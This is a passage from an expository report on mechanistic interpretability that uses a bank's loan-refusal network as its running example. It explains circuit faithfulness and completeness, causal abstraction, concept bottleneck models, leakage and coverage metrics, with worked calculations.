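| Pythia-1b | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Pythia-1.4b | 0.39 | 0.37 |

In the largest model, only 21 to 27 percent of connections appeared in all three searches on the same kind of words. The circuits were still almost interchangeable, since a circuit tested on a different sample of the same kind kept 99 to 102 percent of its accuracy. A small core of connections was common to all five sets of words, and the full circuits were more accurate than this core alone. In every model except the smallest, the connections found for at least three of the five sets recovered at least 99 percent of that difference in accuracy.

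To check that these tests could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small networks to follow one of two rules, depending on a cue at the start of the prompt, and confirmed by ablation that the rules relied on different components. Circuits for different rules had an overlap of only 0.21, and adding the connections specific to one rule didn't help with the other. The search can evidently tell two mechanisms apart when two exist, so the many circuits it found for the copying task seem to be versions of a single mechanism.

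Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion. They varied the sentence pattern instead of the words. In one experiment, GPT-2 had to choose a singular or plural verb after phrases such as "The book on the table", and they found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 examples. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. Wu and colleagues argue that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because people can phrase the task in countless ways. Training models with far fewer active connections didn't solve the problem.

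The two papers conflict less than their titles suggest. Bayat Makou and colleagues show that a low overlap does not establish that two mechanisms differ, which weakens Wu and colleagues' inference. But Wu and colleagues' overlap is near zero, much lower than the other paper's 0.37, and changing a sentence's pattern may change the computation in a way that swapping common words for rare ones does not. Wu and colleagues also used one example's circuit to try to push the model towards plural verbs on another example, and the model moved towards singular ones. That is better evidence of a real difference than the overlap, though it is only one case.

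The bank needs repeated searches to give the same translation, even if the circuits differ. If two searches produce circuits that share 40 percent of their connections, the regulator has reason to care only if the translations differ, for example if one is "heavy debts and missed payments" and the other is "short credit history". The engineers can check whether the translation stays the same by repeating the search several times, keeping the connections that most runs find (as Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend), and testing whether the reasons hold for different kinds of applications.

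Faithfulness also varies from one example to the next. Wu and colleagues report the distance between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, which they call unfaithfulness. For one sentence it was 0.267 with a circuit of 31 connections, then rose to about 80 when they allowed more connections. They trace such extreme values mainly to the denominator of the ratio, which is close to zero when the full model barely responds to the difference between the two inputs. Suppose the bank's circuit misses the network's refusal score by 0.5 for two applicants. The unfaithfulness is 0.125 for the applicant whose score is 4 above the baseline, but 5 for the one whose score is only 0.1 above it. Hanna and Mueller's 3.48 is an average of such ratios over many sentences, so a few extreme values could have inflated it.

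Wu and colleagues call this variation largely benign, since the circuit's actual error may be small. But if a bank uses a fixed threshold, a small error can still reverse a decision. If the second applicant scores 0.1 in the full network and −0.4 in the circuit, the network refuses her but the circuit would have approved her. The bank should therefore report the ratio together with the error in points and the number of decisions the circuit reverses.

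### Testing a whole line of reasoning

Running a circuit on its own tests whether it produces the right output, but not whether the network gets there by the steps in the explanation. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing those steps. Researchers write down a simple algorithm with named variables, match each variable to part of the network's activations, and check whether changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as making the matching change in the network.

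Mueller and colleagues illustrate this with addition. To add 17 and 25, the pencil-and-paper algorithm carries a one and gets 42. To add 30 and 47, it carries nothing. If the algorithm adds 17 and 25 but uses the carry from the second sum, it gets 32. The researchers make the same swap in the language model, replacing the activations they have matched to the carry with those from the second sum. If the model also answers 32, this supports the match between those activations and the carry. Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps in which the algorithm and the model agree.

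A hypothesis can fail this test. Mueller and colleagues used a method that looks for a variable along a few directions in the activations. For science questions, it found the variable for the answer with up to 99 percent accuracy in Llama-3.1 8B. For the carry in addition problems, it reached only 65 percent in the same model and 35 percent in Gemma-2 2B, even at the best layer. Either these models don't add the way people do, or they store the carry in a form the method couldn't find. The benchmark results also show a problem for translation, because SAE features, which researchers usually name, matched variables no better than raw neurons did.

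### Why many explanations pass

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether only one explanation can pass such tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit, and 85 circuits reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each of these had about 536 valid interpretations of its neurons as logical steps. When they started from algorithms instead, they tried only two and found 159 ways of matching them to the network, with perfect matches for both.

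Suppose the bank's network sends an application for manual review when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a default. On one reading, the network checks whether at least one agency reports a default, then whether both do, and sends the application for review if the first is true and the second isn't. On another reading, it checks whether only the first agency reports a default, then whether only the second does, and sends the application for review if either is true. Both readings predict the network's decision in every case, but only the first includes a check for whether both agencies report a default. If the bank told a customer that the network had checked this, its statement would be true only on the first reading.

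As the hidden layers went from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Training a network on several functions at once reduced the number, so multiple explanations may be less of a problem in large models that do many things. But part of a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still contained 3,209 valid circuits, and the copying circuits show that the problem persists in language models with over a billion parameters.

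*The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves a more general result about causal abstraction. If researchers can use a map of any complexity to match a network's activations to an algorithm's variables, they can match any algorithm that solves a task to any network that solves the same task. The proof assumes that the set of possible inputs is countable, that every layer preserves all the information about the input, that every output can be reached from every layer, and that the network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order. The first two assumptions are plausible for language models, but Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that the third can fail.

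In their experiments, they went further than the theorem by matching an algorithm to networks that couldn't do the task. The task was to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. The algorithm first works out the order in which the names appear. With a sufficiently complex map, it matched language models with random weights in 100 percent of swaps. An untrained model's activations still contain the whole sentence in scrambled form, so a powerful map can compute the right answer itself and then adjust the activations to make the model produce it.

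Together, these results support an argument about what a successful test can establish.

1. Researchers accept an explanation if it predicts the network's outputs, including its outputs after interventions.
2. Many explanations can meet this standard for the same network, and some of them disagree about its intermediate steps.
3. Meeting the standard therefore doesn't establish which steps the network takes.
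4. The more complex the map from activations to concepts, the more explanations can meet the standard. With no limit, almost all of them can.
5. A successful test is therefore evidence about the network only if researchers limited the map, and readers can judge it only if they know the limit.

The second premise is certain for tiny networks and likely for large ones, where nobody can count all the explanations. Whether the third point matters is more open to dispute. Méloux and colleagues describe a pragmatic view on which an explanation only has to be good for prediction and control, so having several good explanations is not a problem. A bank supervisor who wants to forecast losses could accept this, but a refused applicant could not, at least if the competing explanations give different reasons. Many competing explanations won't give different reasons, though. All 85 circuits in the small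 network compute the same function of the same two inputs, and the bank can check which entries on the application form affect a decision by changing them. The problem is most serious for intermediate concepts between the form and the decision, such as "unstable finances", because the engineers can't edit these on the form.

### Restricting and disclosing the map

For a translation, the map is the step from activations to expert concepts. Sutter and colleagues advise researchers to use only linear maps, which read concepts from directions in the activations, if they have reason to think the network stores the concepts that way. In their experiments, a linear map couldn't match the algorithm to an untrained model. The map's accuracy rose roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100 percent only at the end of training. But networks appear to store some concepts in more complicated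 ways, and a linear map would miss them. Linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that they too can perform some of the computation themselves, so the restriction isn't a complete safeguard.

Testing the map on new cases offers more protection. When Sutter and colleagues trained a complex map on some names, it failed on others. The bank's engineers could therefore report what kind of map they used, which applications they fitted it to, and how well it worked on applications of a different kind and on an untrained copy of the network. If the same procedure also finds "debts too high for her income" in the untrained copy, the regulator should give the result little weight.

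Another response is to use a stricter definition of faithfulness. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, define explanatory faithfulness as how well an explanation fits the model's internal states at each layer, as well as its output. By this definition, an explanation that correctly predicts every refusal but gets the model's intermediate steps wrong would be unfaithful. To apply the definition, researchers still have to decide how to compare an explanation in words with internal states, which are lists of numbers.

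Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2024) make that comparison explicit in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*. They require two translations, one from the network's activations into concepts and one from concepts back into activations the network can use. At the bank, the first might turn an activation into "debts too high: yes", and the second would turn "yes" into a typical activation for an applicant with heavy debts. An explanation then has to meet four conditions, which they call axioms.

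| | One step of the explanation | All steps up to that point |
|---|---|---|
| Translate activations into concepts | The step gives the same concepts as the network | The chain gives the same concepts as the network |
| Translate concepts back into activations | Putting the step into the network leaves its output unchanged | Putting the chain into the network leaves its output unchanged |

For each condition, researchers report the share of inputs on which it fails. The right-hand column is necessary because errors add up. If each of five steps fails on a different 5 percent of applications, the chain fails on 25 percent. Palumbo and colleagues point out that interchange intervention accuracy compares only outputs, so it does not directly check the top row.

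Researchers tested the conditions on a small network that determines whether ten logical statements about five variables can all be true together. Its last layers contain 34 neurons that each respond to certain combinations of values. The researchers wrote a simple and a more detailed description of these neurons. The simple description gave the wrong internal state for about 31 percent of inputs, compared with 18 percent for the detailed one. But when the researchers put the descriptions into the network, the simple one changed the output for only 0.3 percent of inputs, and the detailed one for 1.3 percent. Judged by outputs alone, the simple description would have looked better, even though it was less accurate about what happens inside the network.

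The researchers counted a neuron as active above 0.5, but they also had to set active neurons to 2 when they translated the descriptions back into activations and put them into the network. Without this boost, the simple description changed about 13 percent of outputs and the detailed one about 25 percent. They disclose the boost, but a reader who didn't know about it would think the descriptions fit the network better than they do.

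Palumbo and colleagues say that their conditions are necessary but may not be sufficient, and researchers still have to choose both translations. How finely a concept is defined also affects how hard the conditions are to meet. The team tested a well-known explanation of a network that adds numbers and starts again from zero at 113. When they treated two internal states as the same if they had the same effect on later steps, the explanation matched the network on every input they tested. When they instead compared the values at one step, rounded to one decimal place, it failed on essentially all of them. The bank's engineers might likewise find that "debts too high for her income" passes but "debts equal to 45 percent of her income" fails, in which case the bank should claim only the first.

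## Completeness: what an explanation leaves out

A circuit can match a network's decisions almost perfectly and still omit one of the reasons for them. Suppose the bank's network refuses anyone with heavy debts or missed payments. Out of 1,000 applicants it refuses 200, of whom 150 have both problems, 40 have only heavy debts and 10 have only missed payments. If the engineers find a circuit that detects only heavy debts, its decisions agree with the network's for 990 of the 1,000 applicants.

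The circuit gets only ten decisions wrong, but refusal letters based on it would mislead many more people. Missed payments were enough to refuse 160 applicants, but none of their letters would mention missed payments. The 150 who also had high debts would be told, correctly, that their debts were too high, but any who paid them off and reapplied would be refused again. The bank would also probably be breaking Regulation B, which requires it to state every principal reason for a refusal.

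### Removing the same parts from circuit and model

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how a small version of GPT-2 completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Three attention heads, components that copy information from one word to another, seemed to supply the right name. But when the researchers ablated all three, the model's preference for the right name fell by only 5 percent, because other heads supplied the name instead. The circuit was incomplete without these backup heads, so the researchers added eight of them.

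To catch such omissions, they defined completeness as agreement between circuit and model after any set of the circuit's components has gone from both. Let F be the average output, C the circuit, M the full model and K the set of components they remove. The circuit is complete if

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

is small for every possible K. Removing nothing is one of the possibilities, so a complete circuit must also be faithful.

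At the bank, the network and the circuit that detects only debts might both give a score of 3 to an applicant with heavy debts and missed payments. If the engineers ablate the debt component in both, the circuit's score drops to its baseline of −1, while the network still gives 3 because of the missed payments. The gap of 4 shows that the circuit leaves out missed payments.

Researchers can't check every K, because each extra component doubles the number of sets. A circuit with 30 components has about a billion sets, and each one requires running the model on many examples. Wang and colleagues therefore tried three ways of choosing which components to remove: picking them at random, taking all heads with the same function, and using a greedy search that added one component at a time to make the gap as large as possible.

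The results suggest that a circuit can pass random checks and still be missing something large. The random sets and the groups of similar heads produced only small gaps, but the greedy search found sets with gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the full model's preference for the right name. Most of these sets mixed heads with different functions, and the researchers could not say what they had in common.

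The same experiments show that faithfulness is a poor guide to completeness. The researchers' circuit differed from the model's preference by 0.46, or 13 percent. A simpler circuit without the backup heads differed by only 0.1, but tests on random sets of components were enough to show that it was incomplete.

A circuit that included the whole network would be complete, so Wang and colleagues also required minimality, meaning that every component must make a clear difference to the circuit's output, at least after some other components have been removed. For example, if an applicant's missed payments and debt are each enough for refusal, removing the missed-payment component from a complete circuit changes nothing while the debt component remains, but reverses the refusal once the debt component is gone. All the heads in the GPT-2 circuit passed, though some contributed as little as 1 percent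 of the original preference. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) offers a way to judge such figures by comparing a circuit statistically with random ones.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

A search may find or miss a reason depending on how the network combines it with others. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) analyses this with three kinds of gate. An AND gate needs all its inputs, an OR gate needs any one of them, and an ADDER gate sums their contributions, like the points on a credit scorecard.

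Engineers can test an input in two directions. In noising, they start from the real application and replace one component's value with its value from an altered copy. In denoising, they start from the altered copy and restore one component's real value, as the patching example did with the applicant's debts.

Suppose an applicant has both heavy debts and missed payments, and the altered copy has neither. Noising either component alone doesn't change the refusal, because the other is enough to cause it. Denoising identifies both components, because restoring either one to its original value in the altered copy causes a refusal.

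With an AND gate, the results are reversed. Suppose the network refuses a loan only when it is large and the applicant is self-employed. Noising either the loan-size component or the self-employment component cancels the refusal, so noising finds both. Denoising them one at a time finds neither, because restoring one component to a copy that lacks both doesn't bring back the refusal.

Chen and colleagues worked out that each of the three standard kinds of search can find every input of an ADDER gate.

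| Search method | How it chooses connections | What it misses with noising | What it misses with denoising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy search | Tests them in turn and discards those that seem not to matter | Some inputs of OR gates | Some inputs of AND gates |
| Linear estimation | Estimates every effect at once from slopes | All inputs of OR gates | All inputs of AND gates |
| Differentiable masks | Trains an adjustable weight for each connection | Some inputs of OR gates | Some inputs of AND gates |

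Most published methods use noising, so they tend to miss alternative reasons. With greedy search, the reason that remains can depend on the order of the tests. If the engineers test debts first, they discard debts because the missed payments keep the refusal in place. The search then keeps missed payments because they have become essential. If the engineers test missed payments first, they end up with debts instead, so the same applicant could get a different refusal letter.

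Requiring a small circuit makes this worse. Chen and colleagues prove that the smallest circuit with the best possible faithfulness contains every input of the AND and ADDER gates but only one input of each OR gate. A search that rewards faithfulness and small size will therefore drop alternative reasons even when it works as intended.

They therefore run both kinds of test. Connections that only noising finds belong to AND gates, those that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and those that both find belong to ADDER gates. They tried this on GPT-2 with three tasks, including the one with Mary and John, and measured completeness by removing the whole circuit from the model. Removing the combined circuits damaged performance more than removing noising circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between runs. For circuits of 5,000 connections found with differentiable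 masks, the average difference between two runs fell by about 510 to 690 connections, depending on the task. Some of the variation between repeated searches may therefore come from OR gates.

Removing the whole circuit is much quicker than trying every K, but it is a weaker test. Removing "self-employed" is enough to stop the refusals of large loans, so a circuit that contained only that condition would pass, even though a letter based on it would omit the size of the loan. Engineers also need to check faithfulness, which this circuit would fail because it could not produce the refusals on its own.

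Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their contribution is mostly theoretical, because the combined circuits are about as faithful as the ordinary ones. Their analysis predicts this, since faithfulness doesn't depend on finding every input of an OR gate. In practice, the method sorts the gates correctly only if the noising and denoising circuits are about the same size. If one is much larger, the method mistakes some ADDER gates for AND or OR gates.

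Some missing inputs would not change a translation. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) notes that a redundant component may affect the output only when the main circuit is ablated. In the task with Mary and John, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, while the AND gates usually joined components with different functions. If the bank's network calculates the debt-to-income ratio twice, a circuit with only one of the calculations still gives the right reason. The engineers therefore need to look for OR gates whose inputs match different expert concepts.

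### Whether a list of concepts is enough

Engineers may have a list of concepts without knowing the circuit that connects them. *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and colleagues, 2019) measures how well a network could perform using only those concepts.

They split the network f at one layer. The earlier layers turn an input x into an activation, and the later layers, h, turn the activation into a prediction. For each concept, they multiply the activation by the concept's direction to get a score. (They discard scores below a threshold, because a low score means only that the input is not close to the concept.) The list of scores is v(x). They then train a decoder, g, to turn these scores back into an activation that h can use. The concept completeness score is

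η = (A_concepts − A_chance) ÷ (A_model − A_chance)

A_model is the accuracy of the original network. A_concepts is the accuracy of h(g(v(x))) with the best possible decoder, or in practice the best one that training finds. A_chance is the accuracy of guessing, and subtracting it makes a useless list score 0. A list that preserves the network's full accuracy scores 1.

Suppose the bank's network predicts with 90 percent accuracy whether borrowers will repay, a version restricted to three concepts reaches 80 percent, and random guessing gives 50 percent. The completeness score is (80 − 50) ÷ (90 − 50), or 0.75. But if 80 percent of borrowers repay, the restricted version could reach 80 percent by ignoring the concepts and always predicting repayment. With 80 percent as the baseline, the score is 0. The bank should therefore use the accuracy of the best guess possible without the concepts as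 its baseline.

Researchers don't always subtract a baseline. *GCExplainer* (Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues, 2021) uses "completeness score" to mean the plain accuracy of a classifier given only the concepts, and reports an average of 0.753 over several datasets. If the original model were perfectly accurate on two equally common classes, a concept classifier with an accuracy of 0.753 would score only about 0.51 on Yeh and colleagues' measure.

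The score's main strength is that it judges concepts together. Yeh and colleagues illustrate this with "exclusive or". Suppose again that the bank's network sends an application for manual review when exactly one of two credit agencies reports a default, and that each agency independently reports one for half of all applicants. Someone who knows only one agency's report can do no better than guess the network's decision, because it still depends on the other report. Each concept therefore scores 0 alone, but the two together score 1.

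With more inputs, "exclusive or" is true when an odd number of them are true. An engineer who knows nine of ten inputs still can't do better than chance, because the tenth decides whether the total is odd. A search that added one concept at a time and stopped when the score failed to rise would stop at the first concept. To divide the credit fairly, Yeh and colleagues average how much each concept adds over all the orders in which the concepts could be added. With two agencies, a report adds nothing if it comes first and everything if it comes second, so each gets half the credit.

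### Sufficient concepts that the model ignores

A high completeness score doesn't show that the network uses the concepts, because the decoder can learn to infer what the network does use from concepts that are only correlated with it. The network in the earlier example stores postcodes but multiplies them by zero. If heavy debts are common in some postcodes and rare in others, a decoder could learn to turn a postcode into a typical activation for someone with heavy or light debts. The later layers would then get many decisions right, and "postcode" would score well even though it had no effect on anyone's application.

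Yeh and colleagues limit this by keeping the network's own later layers instead of training a new classifier, but their decoder is flexible. In their experiments it is a small neural network with 500 hidden units. Even meaningless concepts can score well. A mathematical result in *Concept Flow Models* (2026) implies that random directions will usually preserve the differences between classes once there are roughly as many directions as neurons in the layer. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* (Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar, 2022) gives a simpler version of the score, without a threshold. On that version, 50 random directions in a layer of 50 neurons would almost certainly score 1, because they would contain enough information to rebuild every activation exactly. The bank should compare its list's score with that of the same number of random directions.

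*An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues, 2024) proposes three axioms for any measure of a concept's influence. The measure should add up contributions from individual examples, stay the same if an example is split into two with the same total probability, and be high when concept and prediction agree. The paper also replaces the true labels in the score with the model's own predictions, since whether a borrower repaid has no bearing on what influenced the bank's decision. Without this change, a version of the network restricted to concepts could still score 1 if it were as accurate as the full network but made its mistakes on different applicants.

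For a single yes-or-no concept and a yes-or-no decision, Feng and colleagues prove that the part of the score that depends on the concept can be calculated from how often the concept and the decision occur together. In the opening example, the network refused all 190 applicants with heavy debts and 10 of the other 810. If we predict refusal for applicants with heavy debts and approval for everyone else, we match the network 99 percent of the time. Predicting approval for everyone would match it 80 percent of the time, so the completeness score for heavy debts alone is (99 − 80) ÷ (100 − 80), or 0.95. This is close to the maximum of 1, even though the list omits a reason that applied to 160 people.

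Feng and colleagues conclude that the completeness score measures whether a concept is sufficient for a prediction, while TCAV, under certain conditions, measures something closer to whether it is necessary. They present this as an interpretation of the two methods and a faster way to calculate them, more than as a criticism. But if co-occurrence is enough to calculate the score, the score can't distinguish a concept the network uses from one that merely accompanies its decisions, and an intervention is needed to tell them apart.

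A low score is more informative. If a well-trained decoder can't recover the network's decisions from the bank's list, the list is probably missing something. In that case, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar suggest labelling more concepts.

### Models that decide through named concepts

Engineers can build a network that has to use concepts they have chosen, instead of trying to explain a network after it has been trained. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, has two parts. The first estimates the concepts from the input, and the second computes the output from those estimates alone. People have to label the training examples with the concepts as well as the correct outputs.

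The bank's version might calculate a refusal score as 4 × heavy debts + 5 × missed payments − 3, and refuse anyone above 0. An applicant with estimates of 0.9 for heavy debts and 0.2 for missed payments scores 1.6. Her debts contribute 3.6 points and her payment record contributes 1, so the bank can see from the formula that her debts are the main reason for the refusal. If a loan officer finds that the debts belong to someone else with the same name and changes the heavy-debts estimate to 0, her score drops to −2 and she gets the loan.

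Such a model can be incomplete, even though it seems complete by construction, because an estimate can carry more information than its name suggests. For example, the first part might estimate missed payments at 0.90 for applicants from one postcode and 0.91 for those from another, and the second part could learn to treat the two groups differently. Researchers call this leakage. Postcode would then be one of the reasons for the decision, even though the decision still passes through "missed payments".

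Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, devised two measures of leakage. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) gives the one for leakage about the decision as

CTL = max(0, (I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y)) ÷ H(y))

Here c is the concept's true value, ĉ is the model's estimate and y is the correct decision. I is mutual information, which is how many bits knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another by, and H(y) is the total uncertainty about the decision. If H(y) is 1 bit, and the true payment record removes 0.3 bits of it while the model's estimate removes 0.4, then CTL is 0.1. The other measure, for leakage between concepts, is how much more information two estimates give about each other than the true values do.

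*Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports CTL, a leakage score, for one training run of each of four designs. A standard concept bottleneck model scored 0.05, and two designs with richer representations of each concept scored 0.10 and 0.11. The fourth scored 0.002 because it predicts the answer from the image instead of from its concepts. A leakage score near zero is therefore reassuring only if the model uses its concepts to predict the answer.

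Engineers can stop the decimals from carrying extra information by rounding every estimate to yes or no, as in the "hard" models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. But such a model can't use any information that the list of concepts omits, which the survey *Towards Intrinsic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2026) identifies as a common cause of lost accuracy. Many designs therefore add a side channel, a set of unnamed numbers that pass from the input to the decision alongside the concepts.

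### Whether leakage can be harmless

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that side channels and other forms of leakage are often worth having. In one experiment, models identified bird species from photographs using 22 named concepts. A strict model was right 47.6 percent of the time, compared with 73.3 percent for a model that had the same concepts and a side channel of 500 unnamed numbers. Both recognised the named concepts about equally well, with an AUC of 0.94.

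The model with the side channel also seemed to use its concepts much as the strict model did. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga listed the five inputs that each model weighted most heavily. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, close to the 4.5 shared by two training runs of the strict model. But 500 small weights can add up to a large effect, so the top five don't show how much of a decision came from the side channel.

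Espinosa Zarlenga also argues that when the list of concepts is incomplete, even a model without leakage can't fully explain its predictions. This seems to confuse having enough concepts to predict accurately with having enough to explain the model's decisions. A model without leakage lacks information about the birds, which makes it less accurate, but its concepts still account for every decision it makes. The bank would have to choose between a model whose decisions it can fully explain and a more accurate one whose decisions it can explain only in part.

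Leakage is benign in Espinosa Zarlenga's sense only if the side channel holds the relevant information that the concepts lack, and information about each named concept stays in the part of the model that changes when a user corrects that concept. Espinosa Zarlenga encourages this by also training the model to answer correctly when all its concepts have been corrected.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, prove in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) that these conditions don't guarantee that corrections will help. A model can come as close as one likes to meeting both and still become much less accurate when a user corrects a concept. Users rarely correct everything, so the researchers tested partial corrections on bird photographs, using 80 lists of 50 concepts and correcting the concepts in 512 random orders. With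 Espinosa Zarlenga's training method, the model's average error was at some point worse than with no corrections in 91.2 percent of these sequences. An extra penalty for harmful corrections reduced this to 51.4 percent and reduced the average size of the worst harm by 92.6 percent, with almost no loss of accuracy.

This could matter to an applicant who successfully disputes a missed payment. The loan officer changes the missed-payment concept to "no", but the side channel may still hold patterns from the mistaken record. The rest of the model then receives a combination that may never have appeared in training, and the applicant's refusal score could even rise. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) proposes a design that also updates the parts of the side channel statistically linked to the corrected concept.

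### Language models with built-in concepts

Engineers have also applied this idea to language models. In February 2026, the company Guide Labs released *Steerling-8B* (2026), a model with 8 billion parameters. As Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain, the company first built a library of more than 33,000 concepts and used it to label over a trillion tokens of text. Just before the model chooses a token, it splits its activation into three parts:

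activation = known concepts + unknown concepts + remainder

The known concepts have names from the library. The model learns the unknown ones during training, and there are far more of them. The model's last step is linear, so each part's contribution to a token's score can be calculated exactly.

The model's average benchmark results are within about 10 percent of those of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. Madsen and colleagues also trained smaller models with and without the concepts, and found that the loss in performance did not grow as the models got larger.

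The remainder is whatever the concepts fail to capture, so the three parts would add up exactly even if every name were wrong, and the exact sum doesn't make the named concepts complete. Training randomly switches off the remainder to discourage the model from relying on it. One of the company's four measures of interpretability is the share of a token's score that comes from concepts, but this counts unknown concepts as well as known ones. If known concepts contributed 1 point, unknown concepts 8 and the remainder 1, the share would be 90 percent, although known concepts supplied only 10 percent.

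Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim to make the whole model understandable. They also describe how a concept labelled "sports" could carry hidden information about gender. The concept's reported contribution would then be correct, but its label would be incomplete.

### Rudin's case against explaining opaque models

The best-known argument for models like these comes from Cynthia Rudin's *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). Rudin, a computer scientist, argued that an explanation of an opaque model can't be completely faithful. If it were, it would be equivalent to the model, and nobody would need the original. The explanation must therefore be wrong somewhere, and the person relying on it may not know where.

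Rudin also rejected the assumption that interpretable models have to be less accurate, at least when the data consist of meaningful fields. Many models often fit such data about equally well, so some are likely to be simple. One of Rudin's examples was a short list of rules, based on age and criminal history, that predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, a commercial program used in American courts. Rudin suggested that nobody should use an opaque model for a high-stakes decision if an interpretable one performs as well.

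The argument about faithfulness is too strong if it is meant to rule out every explanation of an opaque model. A refusal letter has to state the reasons for one decision, not reproduce the whole network, and the engineers can test those reasons by intervention. But Rudin's worry is reasonable, because the OR gates show that an explanation can pass the usual tests and still omit a reason, with no sign that anything is missing.

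Rudin's advice is harder to follow when the input is an image or free text, because somebody has to turn it into concepts first. A concept bottleneck model can show exactly how "unstable finances" affected a decision, but an applicant who disputes that estimate can't see how the network produced it. The bird experiment also suggests that using a short list of concepts can reduce accuracy, since the strict model was 25.7 percentage points less accurate than the one with a side channel.

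The bank's application form is much closer to the data Rudin had in mind. The bank could train a scorecard on the form's forty clearly defined fields and compare its predictions with the network's. If the scorecard predicted as well, the bank could replace the network with it and calculate each factor's contribution exactly, instead of searching for it. The bank would still have to choose a comparison group for the applicant before it could name the main reason for its decision.

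## What a coverage percentage measures

If the bank keeps its network instead of switching to a scorecard, it has to answer the regulator's "how much" question with a percentage, which depends on what the bank counts. Researchers have counted cases, variation in activations, prediction loss and influence on the output. The word "coverage" can refer to any of these or to something else. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a coverage figure of 77 percent is how often an AI judge preferred one SAE's features to another's as a complete description of a conversation turn. An SAE's features could be preferred every time and still leave most of the model unexplained.

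### Counting cases

Suppose the bank's network refuses 900 of 1,000 applications, and the engineers write a rule in credit officers' terms that predicts its decisions. The rule agrees with the network on 940 applications, or 94 percent. But someone who predicted refusal every time would already agree with the network on 900. The rule improves on that by 40 applications out of a possible 100, so it closes 40 percent of the remaining gap:

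(94 − 90) ÷ (100 − 90) = 0.40

The average can also hide a group for which the rule works badly. Suppose all 60 disagreements are among the 150 self-employed applicants. The rule then agrees with the network on every other applicant, but on only 90 of these 150, or 60 percent. It might simply predict refusal for all 150, including the 60 the network approved.

The bank could also count only the refusals. This rule reproduces all 900 of them, so the bank could truthfully report 100 percent coverage.

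| What the bank counts | Result | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals that the rule predicts | 900 of 900 | 100% |
| Applications on which rule and network agree | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
| The same, for self-employed applicants only | 90 of 150 | 60% |
| Improvement over always predicting refusal | 40 of 100 | 40% |

All four figures describe the same rule and the same network. A regulator needs at least the second and fourth, plus the lowest figure for any sizeable group. None shows that the network follows the rule, since a rule about one broker's clients can match most refusals even if the network doesn't use it. The figures also describe only these 1,000 applicants, and the bank would need a statistical guarantee to extend them to future applicants.

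### Variation in activations

Engineers who train an SAE usually report how well it rebuilds the network's activations. The standard measure is the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

FVE = 1 − Σ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ Σ‖x − x̄‖²

Here x is an activation, x̂ is its reconstruction, x̄ is the average activation, and the sums run over many inputs. Suppose one neuron has the values 2, 4, 6 and 8 for four applicants, and the SAE rebuilds them as 3, 4, 6 and 7. The squared errors add up to 2. Guessing the average of 5 every time would give squared errors of 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20, so the FVE is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the average scores 0, and anything worse than guessing the average has a negative score. (Researchers also use FVE to score explanations of activations written in plain language.)

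The score is often an average over layers that differ a great deal. Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer TopK*, trained several tools of this kind on the language model Qwen3-8B. Their best one left 27 percent of the variance unexplained, for an FVE of 0.73. A version that used the same number of features in every layer left about 5 to 12 percent unexplained in the first few layers but over 40 percent in layers 15 to 19. The new method moved features towards the difficult layers, but this reduced the unexplained share there by less than two percentage points. Coverage is therefore much weaker than the average suggests for an explanation that depends on the middle of the network.

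More basically, variance doesn't measure importance. Suppose 94 percent of the variance in one layer of the bank's network comes from which branch received the application, which later layers ignore. The other 6 percent comes from the applicant's debts. An SAE that reconstructed the branch perfectly and missed the debts would have an FVE of 0.94 but couldn't explain any refusals.

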